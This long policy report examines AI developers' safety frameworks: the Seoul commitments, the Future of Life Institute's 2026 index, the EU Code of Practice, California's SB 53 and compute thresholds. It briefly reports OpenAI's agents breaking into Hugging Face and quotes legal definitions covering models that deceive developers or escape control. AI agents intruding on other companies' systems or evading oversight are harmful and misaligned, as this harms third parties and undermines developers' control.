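- The fault is very likely (4), intermittent (1), fairly rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and evenly spread (1). It scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

Simkin and colleagues accept that a score's exact size means little and that its value lies in comparing hazards. But a comparison that ranks these two equally isn't much use for the severe risks the Seoul commitments were about. Their sample calculation also seems to be only a template. It begins with a disinformation hazard at 49, which the formula can't produce, since its two highest possible scores are 64 and 48.

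Nvidia's document meets some of the Seoul commitments. It names cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as hazards, assigns responsibility for approving the riskiest models, and lists safeguards such as limits on what users can ask. But it doesn't set thresholds for intolerable risk, which signatories agreed to do in paragraph II. A model in Category 5 gets closer review but can still go ahead if the committee approves.

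Nvidia can also lower a model's category by restricting how customers use it. If staff test a category 5 model within a defined set of conditions and block its use outside them, the model can move down to category 4, where a business unit leader can approve it without the committee. This is reasonable if the restriction holds, but the leader is less independent than the committee and would be making the decision when the model's safety depends on the restriction.

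Nvidia published a framework late and kept only part of its promise. Stelling and colleagues gave it 16%, the same as xAI. Nvidia did better than xAI on governance and on reducing risks, but worse on identifying and analysing them.

### Mistral and the 2026 safety index

The French developer Mistral AI had published no framework by December 2025, according to METR. By then it had signed the EU Code of Practice, according to the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It may therefore have given the regulator a framework that the public can't read.

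The Future of Life Institute checked again for its 2026 index and found no published framework from Mistral as of 3 June. That is the latest dated check, so Mistral most likely still had none in late 2026, but this isn't confirmed. Mistral doesn't appear to have explained why it hasn't published. The closest available explanation is the institute's observation that the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. That view would give them less reason to write a policy, but they signed a promise to write one anyway, and the institute's description is a critic's summary of their views.

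Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index, in its first appearance there:

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Published a framework by 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
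| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | No |

The scores use the American grade scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a survey they sent to the companies in April. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. They judged each company against a fixed standard instead of ranking it against the others, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

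A missing framework can't explain much of Mistral's result, because every area has the same weight. A D for safety frameworks, the grade xAI received, is worth about one point and would have raised Mistral's overall score by at most a sixth of a point, to about 0.50. Mistral would then have been just ahead of DeepSeek, but it would still have received an F. Mistral also failed in four other areas, and its best grade was a D- for information sharing.

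Companies also score higher on the index for being open with the institute. One indicator records whether a company answered the survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be made safe. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and xAI didn't return the survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing much of what it does.

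Ranking last among the nine graded companies also doesn't mean ranking last among all the signatories. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment in new ones, but it also required at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company it graded. Nvidia, IBM, Samsung, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute weren't graded, and some of them might have scored lower.

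The same evidence cut-off affects xAI. Its latest framework came into force four weeks after the institute stopped collecting material, so the reviewers saw only earlier versions. They credited xAI with some useful threat modelling, but found no body with defined authority to make or check decisions under the framework. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, below two companies with no framework.

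### The Technology Innovation Institute and Inflection

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, and Inflection AI, an American start-up, were both original signatories. METR listed both as not having published a framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues did the same in a report they revised after Anthropic released a new policy in February 2026, though they may not have rechecked every company. Neither organisation is in the Future of Life Institute's index, so their status in late 2026 is unknown.

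The Technology Innovation Institute has given no known reason for not publishing a framework. An analysis of publication times should count it as unpublished until December 2025 and censor it there, because more recent evidence is lacking. Recording it as having no framework in late 2026 would assume that it published none after December 2025.

Inflection may be a different case from the other signatories. It sent the British government a safety policy in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three co-founders, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and much of its staff. The people who would have written a framework may have been among those who left.

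But the departures came two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection still signed the commitments. Either it had already stopped building frontier models and had little reason to keep its promise, or it still planned to build them and didn't keep it. Losing staff alone doesn't prove that a company has stopped building such models, so the cautious choice is to leave Inflection in the risk set and mark its exit as possible.

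Leaving Inflection out has little effect on the overall pattern. If xAI's draft counts as published on 10 February, excluding Inflection raises the hazard for the last eight days before the deadline from 50% to 55%.

### IBM and Samsung

IBM and Samsung each published a document, and both were on METR's index by about March 2025, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks.

IBM's summary of its existing governance may accurately describe its review boards and approval procedures, but it doesn't set the limits that IBM promised in Seoul. Outsiders can learn from it who would discuss a dangerous model, but not what IBM would do with one.

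Samsung's safety framework covers AI that runs on the company's own devices. Models that fit on a phone have to be far smaller than the leading models, which run in data centres, so the commitments were never meant to cover them.

Both companies have a reasonable defence, although they knew how the commitments defined frontier AI when they signed. If neither was building a frontier model, a document about the AI it had may have seemed more useful than a plan for a model it might never build. But Nvidia was in the same position and still wrote about frontier models, as did Naver and G42.

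Stelling and colleagues list the two companies neither as publishers nor as companies that broke the promise. Counting both companies' documents would raise the number of publishers among the twenty signatories from twelve to fourteen. The other six had published nothing as of December 2025.

### What missing the deadline cost

The clearest consequence of publishing late or not at all was criticism, most of it directed at xAI. When The Midas Project (2025) announced its tracker's results in February, it warned that companies could benefit from the reputation a safety promise brings without keeping the promise. xAI drew further coverage in May, when it missed its own deadline, and in July over Grok 4. None of that later coverage was about Mistral, which had published no framework.

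xAI drew more criticism than companies that stayed silent, partly because it had published a draft and promised a final version by a specific date, which gave reporters a second deadline to check. It was also a more appealing subject for reporters because of Musk and Grok's other problems. Reports on the missed date in May 2025 also mentioned that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, so it is impossible to say how much of the criticism was due to the framework.

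The criticism may have had some effect, since xAI published its final framework a month after the July coverage. But xAI had always said it would publish one, and the final version had fewer thresholds than the draft, although critics had asked for a framework as good as Anthropic's. Mistral faced renewed criticism in July 2026, when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek had received failing grades.

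There is no documented case of a signatory losing a contract because it had no framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships, so neither seems to have expected its record to disqualify it with governments. However, watchdogs that track safety policies don't usually follow procurement, and a customer that quietly chose another supplier would leave no public record.

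Neither the British nor the South Korean government is known to have publicly rebuked a company for missing the deadline, though they may have raised the matter privately.

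## When publication became a legal duty, 2025 and 2026

A developer that broke its Seoul promise faced only criticism. The European Union placed some developers under legal duties on 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models began to apply, and California followed with SB 53 on 1 January 2026. By mid-2026, every document known to have resulted from these laws came from a company that already had a framework.

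### What the EU requires

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to systemic-risk models, those with high-impact capabilities. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The requirement for a document called a framework comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

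Signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but the Code offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get by showing compliance in other ways. Only one of its three chapters deals with frameworks, and that chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that there were about 5 to 15 such companies.

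Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a framework must address at least four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describes the safeguards each level would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

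The Code's standard requires more than several companies had promised voluntarily. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia wouldn't meet it because they have no capability thresholds. Cohere is the only one of the three that has signed the Code, and the standard applies to it only if it has a systemic-risk model.

Under the Code, a company must approve its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, or two weeks before putting the model on the market, whichever comes first. It then has five business days to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, access to the unredacted text.

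Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 September 2026 and plans to release its model on 30 October. The four-week limit falls on 29 September, before the two-week limit of 16 October, so the company has to approve its framework by 29 September and give the AI Office access by 6 October. If it brings the release forward to 5 October, the two-week limit comes first, and the company has to approve the framework by 21 September and share it by 28 September. Even on the tightest schedule, the regulator should be able to read the framework about a week before release.

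The public is entitled to much less. A Code signatory must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. A company doesn't have to publish a summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows enough about how it works.

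### Who signed the Code

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and that Meta had declined. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had said in July that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act's duties but has to show by other means that it meets them, probably under closer scrutiny.

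xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore accepted the duty to write a framework, but has to demonstrate in its own way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the Code. By September, it listed 21, plus xAI. Eight small organisations were no longer on the list, and AI Studio Delta had been added. Most of the companies on either list are not known for frontier models, so the total is a poor guide to how many frameworks to expect.

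Nine of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed at least the safety chapter of the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All but IBM and Mistral had published a framework, or at least a draft, before the Code existed, so those two are the only Seoul signatories that the Code could have led to publish for the first time. The Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or any of the three Chinese developers that signed in Seoul.

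### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before and then asked a group of experts for recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch".

The duty to publish a framework falls on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Sources disagree about who meets this test. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also claims that no existing model comes near the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment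 (2025) cites outside estimates that a few models had crossed it by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie's account is more plausible. If training runs were orders of magnitude too small, hardly any company would fall under the law, which contradicts Brookings' own estimate.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten things a framework must describe:

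1. How the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices.
2. How it sets and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. What safeguards it applies in response to those tests.
4. How it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. How it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards.
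6. When it updates the framework, and when a changed model needs new disclosures.
7. How it protects unreleased weights.
8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
9. What internal governance makes sure that all of this happens.
10. How it manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

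The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten items. A developer has to describe its approach to thresholds, for instance, but it can choose high ones or express them in words instead of numbers. However, developers have to comply with the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to avoid precise promises, since these are easier to break than vague ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the open questions in November 2026.

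A large frontier developer must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law has no grace period. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

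Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine would matter little to the largest companies, although a lawsuit could involve several violations and would also bring bad publicity.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
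| Who must have a framework | Code signatories with a systemic-risk model | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline | Four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | In force since 1 January 2026, with no grace period |
| Who reads the full text | The AI Office | The public, apart from redactions |
| What the public must get | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | The framework itself |
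| Review | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | At least once a year |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU can impose far larger fines, but only California requires developers to make their safety frameworks public. California's law therefore matters more for a record based on publication dates.

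### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026. Developers could publish frameworks during 2026 in anticipation of the New York law, but it didn't yet require them to.

Illinois has followed with SB 315. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on recent and pending state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists SB 315 among those state laws, along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By November, Ziosi and colleagues counted New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by California's. Neither state's law is known to have led a company to publish its first framework.

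A federal law could replace all of these. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a developer that published a framework only because of SB 53 might one day be free to stop.

### New documents from companies that already had frameworks

METR's December 2025 list shows which developers had published frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. It includes all five companies that Brookings names, plus xAI and Amazon. The table below covers these seven, although it is less certain that the law applies to Amazon than to the others.

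| Developer | First framework | Document for SB 53 | Date of that document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | *Frontier Compliance Framework* | 19 December 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | 30 December 2025, revised version in force 30 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | No separate document known, but updated its existing framework | By 3 June 2026 |
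| Meta | February 2025 | No separate document known, but updated its existing framework | By 3 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | No separate document known | Unknown |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No separate document known | Unknown |

An empty entry isn't evidence that a company broke the law, because SB 53 lets a developer use its existing framework if it covers the ten items. The information on Google DeepMind's and Meta's updates comes from the Future of Life Institute. In its 2026 index, the Institute observed that both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require any of the three, so a company could comply and still draw the same criticism.

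**Anthropic** was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which it describes as its view of best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

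SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy as that framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the state would probably have to rely on the narrower ban on misleading statements. A voluntary policy can therefore be more ambitious, because the company risks less by falling short of it, but the public can also rely on it less.

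When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. Two months later it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for retreating from the earlier promise to pause. Anthropic made the change openly, but the law hadn't stopped it from retreating from a promise in its voluntary policy.

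**OpenAI** published its document almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It already had a public framework on 1 January, so the delay doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI (2026) calls that Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The new document has the same title as Microsoft's voluntary framework from February 2025.

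OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* differs very little from its earlier Preparedness Framework on biology and chemistry. The second of its three levels has the same test as High in the earlier framework, and the third closely matches Critical.

The definition of severe harm did change. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the new document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, figures that also appear in SB 53. This brings much smaller disasters within OpenAI's framework, but it may make little practical difference because OpenAI didn't also lower the capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards in biology and chemistry.

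The new document also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable levels, but OpenAI lists none for it. The company calls its approach exploratory and expects to deal with the risk mainly through monitoring after release. It may have set levels in the version it wrote for the EU, but outsiders can't check.

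xAI may have responded to European law before it responded to California's. It had signed the Code's safety chapter by 1 August 2025 and finalized its first framework on 20 August, 18 days after the AI Act's duties began to apply. But the framework was already overdue and xAI was under criticism, so it's impossible to say which pressure mattered most.

### Why the laws produced so few first-time publishers

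When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, every large frontier developer had already published a framework, if the estimates of the law's coverage are right. In that case, the risk set (covered companies that had yet to publish) was empty, and the hazard is undefined because it is zero publications divided by zero companies. Recording it as 0% would wrongly suggest that the law failed to get any company to publish.

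California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. The legislators wanted to standardise the practice and make it binding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign frontier AI laws up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most ambitious bills failed and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

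The influence therefore ran mainly from frameworks to laws, much as ARC Evals and Amodei had hoped in 2023. It is hard to learn from these laws what compulsion can achieve, because a law that covers only companies that have already published can't show whether a reluctant company would obey.

The EU offers a slightly better test because its threshold is ten times lower and its rules apply to any developer that puts a systemic-risk model on the European market. Ten months after those rules began to apply, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index still had no published framework. Mistral is the most informative case of the four because it is based in the EU and had signed the Code. But the Code may not have required Mistral to publish anything, so the lack of a published framework isn't necessarily a breach.

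DeepSeek, which published in December 2026, is the only possible exception known so far. European law is one of several possible explanations for its decision to publish.

The laws also affect developers that had already published frameworks. Before 2026, California couldn't have fined an American developer for taking its framework offline or no longer following it. A large frontier developer must now keep a framework, review it every year and explain major changes. These duties may matter more than the publication of new frameworks.

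### Frameworks that only a regulator can read

The AI Office must treat the frameworks it receives as confidential. An event history based on public documents would therefore treat a company that files a framework but doesn't publish it the same as one that never started writing one.

OpenAI has an unpublished framework, the Safety & Security Framework, which it wrote for the EU. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of that document. OpenAI thus has at least three frameworks, two of them public. The unpublished one doesn't affect OpenAI's place in the event history, because the company published its first framework in 2023. An unpublished framework would, however, determine the place of a company with no earlier one.

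IBM and Mistral are in that position. If both have systemic-risk models covered by the Code, both should have written a framework, but neither, one or both may have done so. Neither is known to have published one, so counting published frameworks is a poor way to estimate how many companies the EU induced to write one.

Delayed publication can also obscure why a company wrote its framework. If a company filed its first framework in March 2026 and published a summary in September 2027, the public record would date the framework 18 months after the company had done the work. An analyst who looked for causes in the summer of 2027 might credit a new law or a scandal from that year, although the company had already written the framework because of the Code.

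Some of these dates may become public later. The Code requires every update to have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, so if a company publishes its framework with that history, an analyst can work out when an earlier version existed.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and a year later for models already on the market, so a developer with only older models faces no enforcement until 2 August 2027.

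Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents and information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Commission could use a request for information to find out whether a Code signatory has a framework, but it doesn't have to publish the request or the answer. It isn't known to have fined any developer over a framework, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the powers are only months old.

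In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project argued that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

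This argument is reasonable, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by writing ambiguously. But SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear promise, and a court might be reluctant to fine a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own rules. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it isn't known to have brought a case against OpenAI or any other developer under SB 53.

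In a more serious incident that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and now wants California to strengthen the law.

The law's definitions help explain the gap. A critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack on another company that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can therefore fall outside the reporting duty, even if the developer had lost control of its agents.

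From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so the public will learn how often developers reported serious failures but not which developers reported them.

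## Developers below the legal thresholds

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires every capable developer to have a framework. The EU Act's strictest rules generally exempt developers whose models took relatively little computing power to train. SB 53 exempts more developers because its compute threshold is higher and it also excuses those with little revenue from publishing a framework.

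### Who each test leaves out

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line | None | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| Can a developer above the compute line avoid the rules? | Yes, if it shows that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones | No |
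| Can the regulator include a model below the compute line? | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No, the legislature would have to change the law |

New York, Illinois and the draft federal Great American AI Act all use California's compute threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). A model below the threshold in California is therefore also below it in New York and Illinois.

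The next table applies the EU and Californian tests to four invented companies that release their models in both places.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^24 | $10 billion | No systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| B | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Systemic-risk duties | Some duties, but no framework |
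| D | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Framework and all other duties |

Company C meets only California's compute test, which makes it a "frontier developer" but not a large one. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires it to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report need only cover basic facts about the model, while large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

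Company C must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A company like C could publish even less if it never released its model. SB 53 requires the transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. The company could use a very powerful model for its own research for years without publishing anything about it, though it would still have to report critical incidents. A large developer, by contrast, has to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use.

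### Estimating training compute

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it when they know a model's size and how much text it learned from:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called "mixture of experts", so only the active ones count.

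DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the necessary figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, both open-weight models:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 744 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Share of the EU line | 33% | 68% |
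| Share of California's line | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Using total parameters by mistake would put DeepSeek-V3 at 6 × 10^25, six times the EU line instead of a third of it.

The formula covers only the main training run, not later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. DeepSeek reported using about 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours on those stages, so they hardly affect its total. They could matter for GLM-5, which would cross the EU threshold if later training added 46% to the estimate. Reaching California's threshold would require adding almost 14 times the original estimate, so the conclusion that GLM-5 falls below that threshold is much safer.

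### Why a capable model can stay below the line

Compute is only one source of a model's capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists better data, optimisation techniques and new model designs. A measure of effective compute would account for such improvements, but neither law adjusts its compute threshold for them.

If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and 5 × 10^25 in 2027. In 2027, a company could therefore train an equally capable model and stay well below California's threshold.

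The compute tests also don't count the computing power a model uses after training to work through each question. The Center for Data Innovation points out that reasoning models use much of their computing power this way.

This gap matters because models near or below the threshold can be among the best available. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the think tank Third Way, lists DeepSeek V4, a successor to V3, as a frontier model. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

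### Fine-tuning, distillation and affiliates

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards California's compute total. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

The rule is less clear when a company modifies somebody else's model. Suppose a start-up spends 10^24 operations adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The result is probably still a frontier model, because the law counts the computing power used in the original training run. But the start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because the law defines one by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use".

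Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if modifying it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that would be more than 10^25 operations.

**Distillation** means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, even if the larger model took 100 times as many. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, so the smaller model most likely counts as a new model with its own low total. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, the total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

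According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that part with language from California's law.

SB 53's revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. A laboratory with no sales could therefore be a large frontier developer if it belonged to a group with enough revenue.

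The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that a developer's affiliates could include its major investors. That would greatly expand the law's reach, since most well-funded AI start-ups have a backer with more than $500 million in revenue. But the definition depends on control, which a minority stake doesn't usually give an investor. A start-up with a dominant investor should still get legal advice before assuming it's exempt.

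### Capable developers outside China that signed nothing

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Apple are American developers with the money or staff to build advanced models. None signed the Seoul commitments or was among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index doesn't cover them, so it is unknown whether any of them has published a framework since then.

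| Developer | Known releases | Revenue test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | None by the end of 2025 | Probably not met | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker, a fine-tuning service, in October 2025 | Probably not met | Unknown |
| Reflection AI | Asimov, a tool for understanding software code, in July 2025 | Probably not met | Unknown |
| Apple | Models for its own devices and services | Met | Probably not met by its 2024 models |

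**Safe Superintelligence** is the clearest example of a company that could fall outside both laws. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, kept it in-house and had low revenue, California would require neither a framework nor a transparency report. The EU's duties apply to developers that put models on the European market, so they might not cover an unreleased model either.

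**Thinking Machines Lab**, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its service Tinker lets customers fine-tune open-weight models that other companies have trained. Neither running such a service nor using it to make a small modification makes a company a frontier developer. The compute test would apply to any large model Thinking Machines trained itself.

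**Reflection AI** also raised $2 billion in 2025, with Nvidia among its investors, and said it would build open-weight frontier models. It planned to release the first in 2026, but no release has been confirmed. Of the four companies, it has the most obvious need for a framework, because a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it.

**Apple** has far more than $500 million in revenue, so only the compute test could exempt it. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained its server model on about 7.4 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model would need more than 2.2 trillion active parameters to cross California's compute threshold, which is implausible for the service Apple was offering. This calculation doesn't cover Apple's newer models. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. If Apple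 only adapts models that Google has trained, it probably won't become a frontier developer under SB 53, however capable its products are.

All four companies never signed the Seoul commitments, so each would enter the risk set only by releasing a comparable model, and the releases in the table don't clearly qualify. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat all four as having refused to publish. A weakness of a rule based on public releases is that Safe Superintelligence might never enter the risk set if it released nothing.

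### The case for fixed thresholds

Thresholds are mainly meant to avoid imposing costs on companies whose models pose little danger. Writing a framework is fairly cheap, but expert evaluations and strong security are expensive. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Raising the threshold to $500 million exempted more of them.

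*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* spells out the same trade-off for compute thresholds. In March 2025, it placed a threshold of 10^26 operations above the frontier and one of 10^25 at the frontier, where models might already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious and would have included DeepSeek-V3, but it might burden developers unnecessarily.

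Any fixed threshold will look arbitrary for cases close to it. The legal research group LawAI made this point in comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that helped shape SB 53. The group compared thresholds to speed limits, which are useful even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. A compute threshold also lets developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

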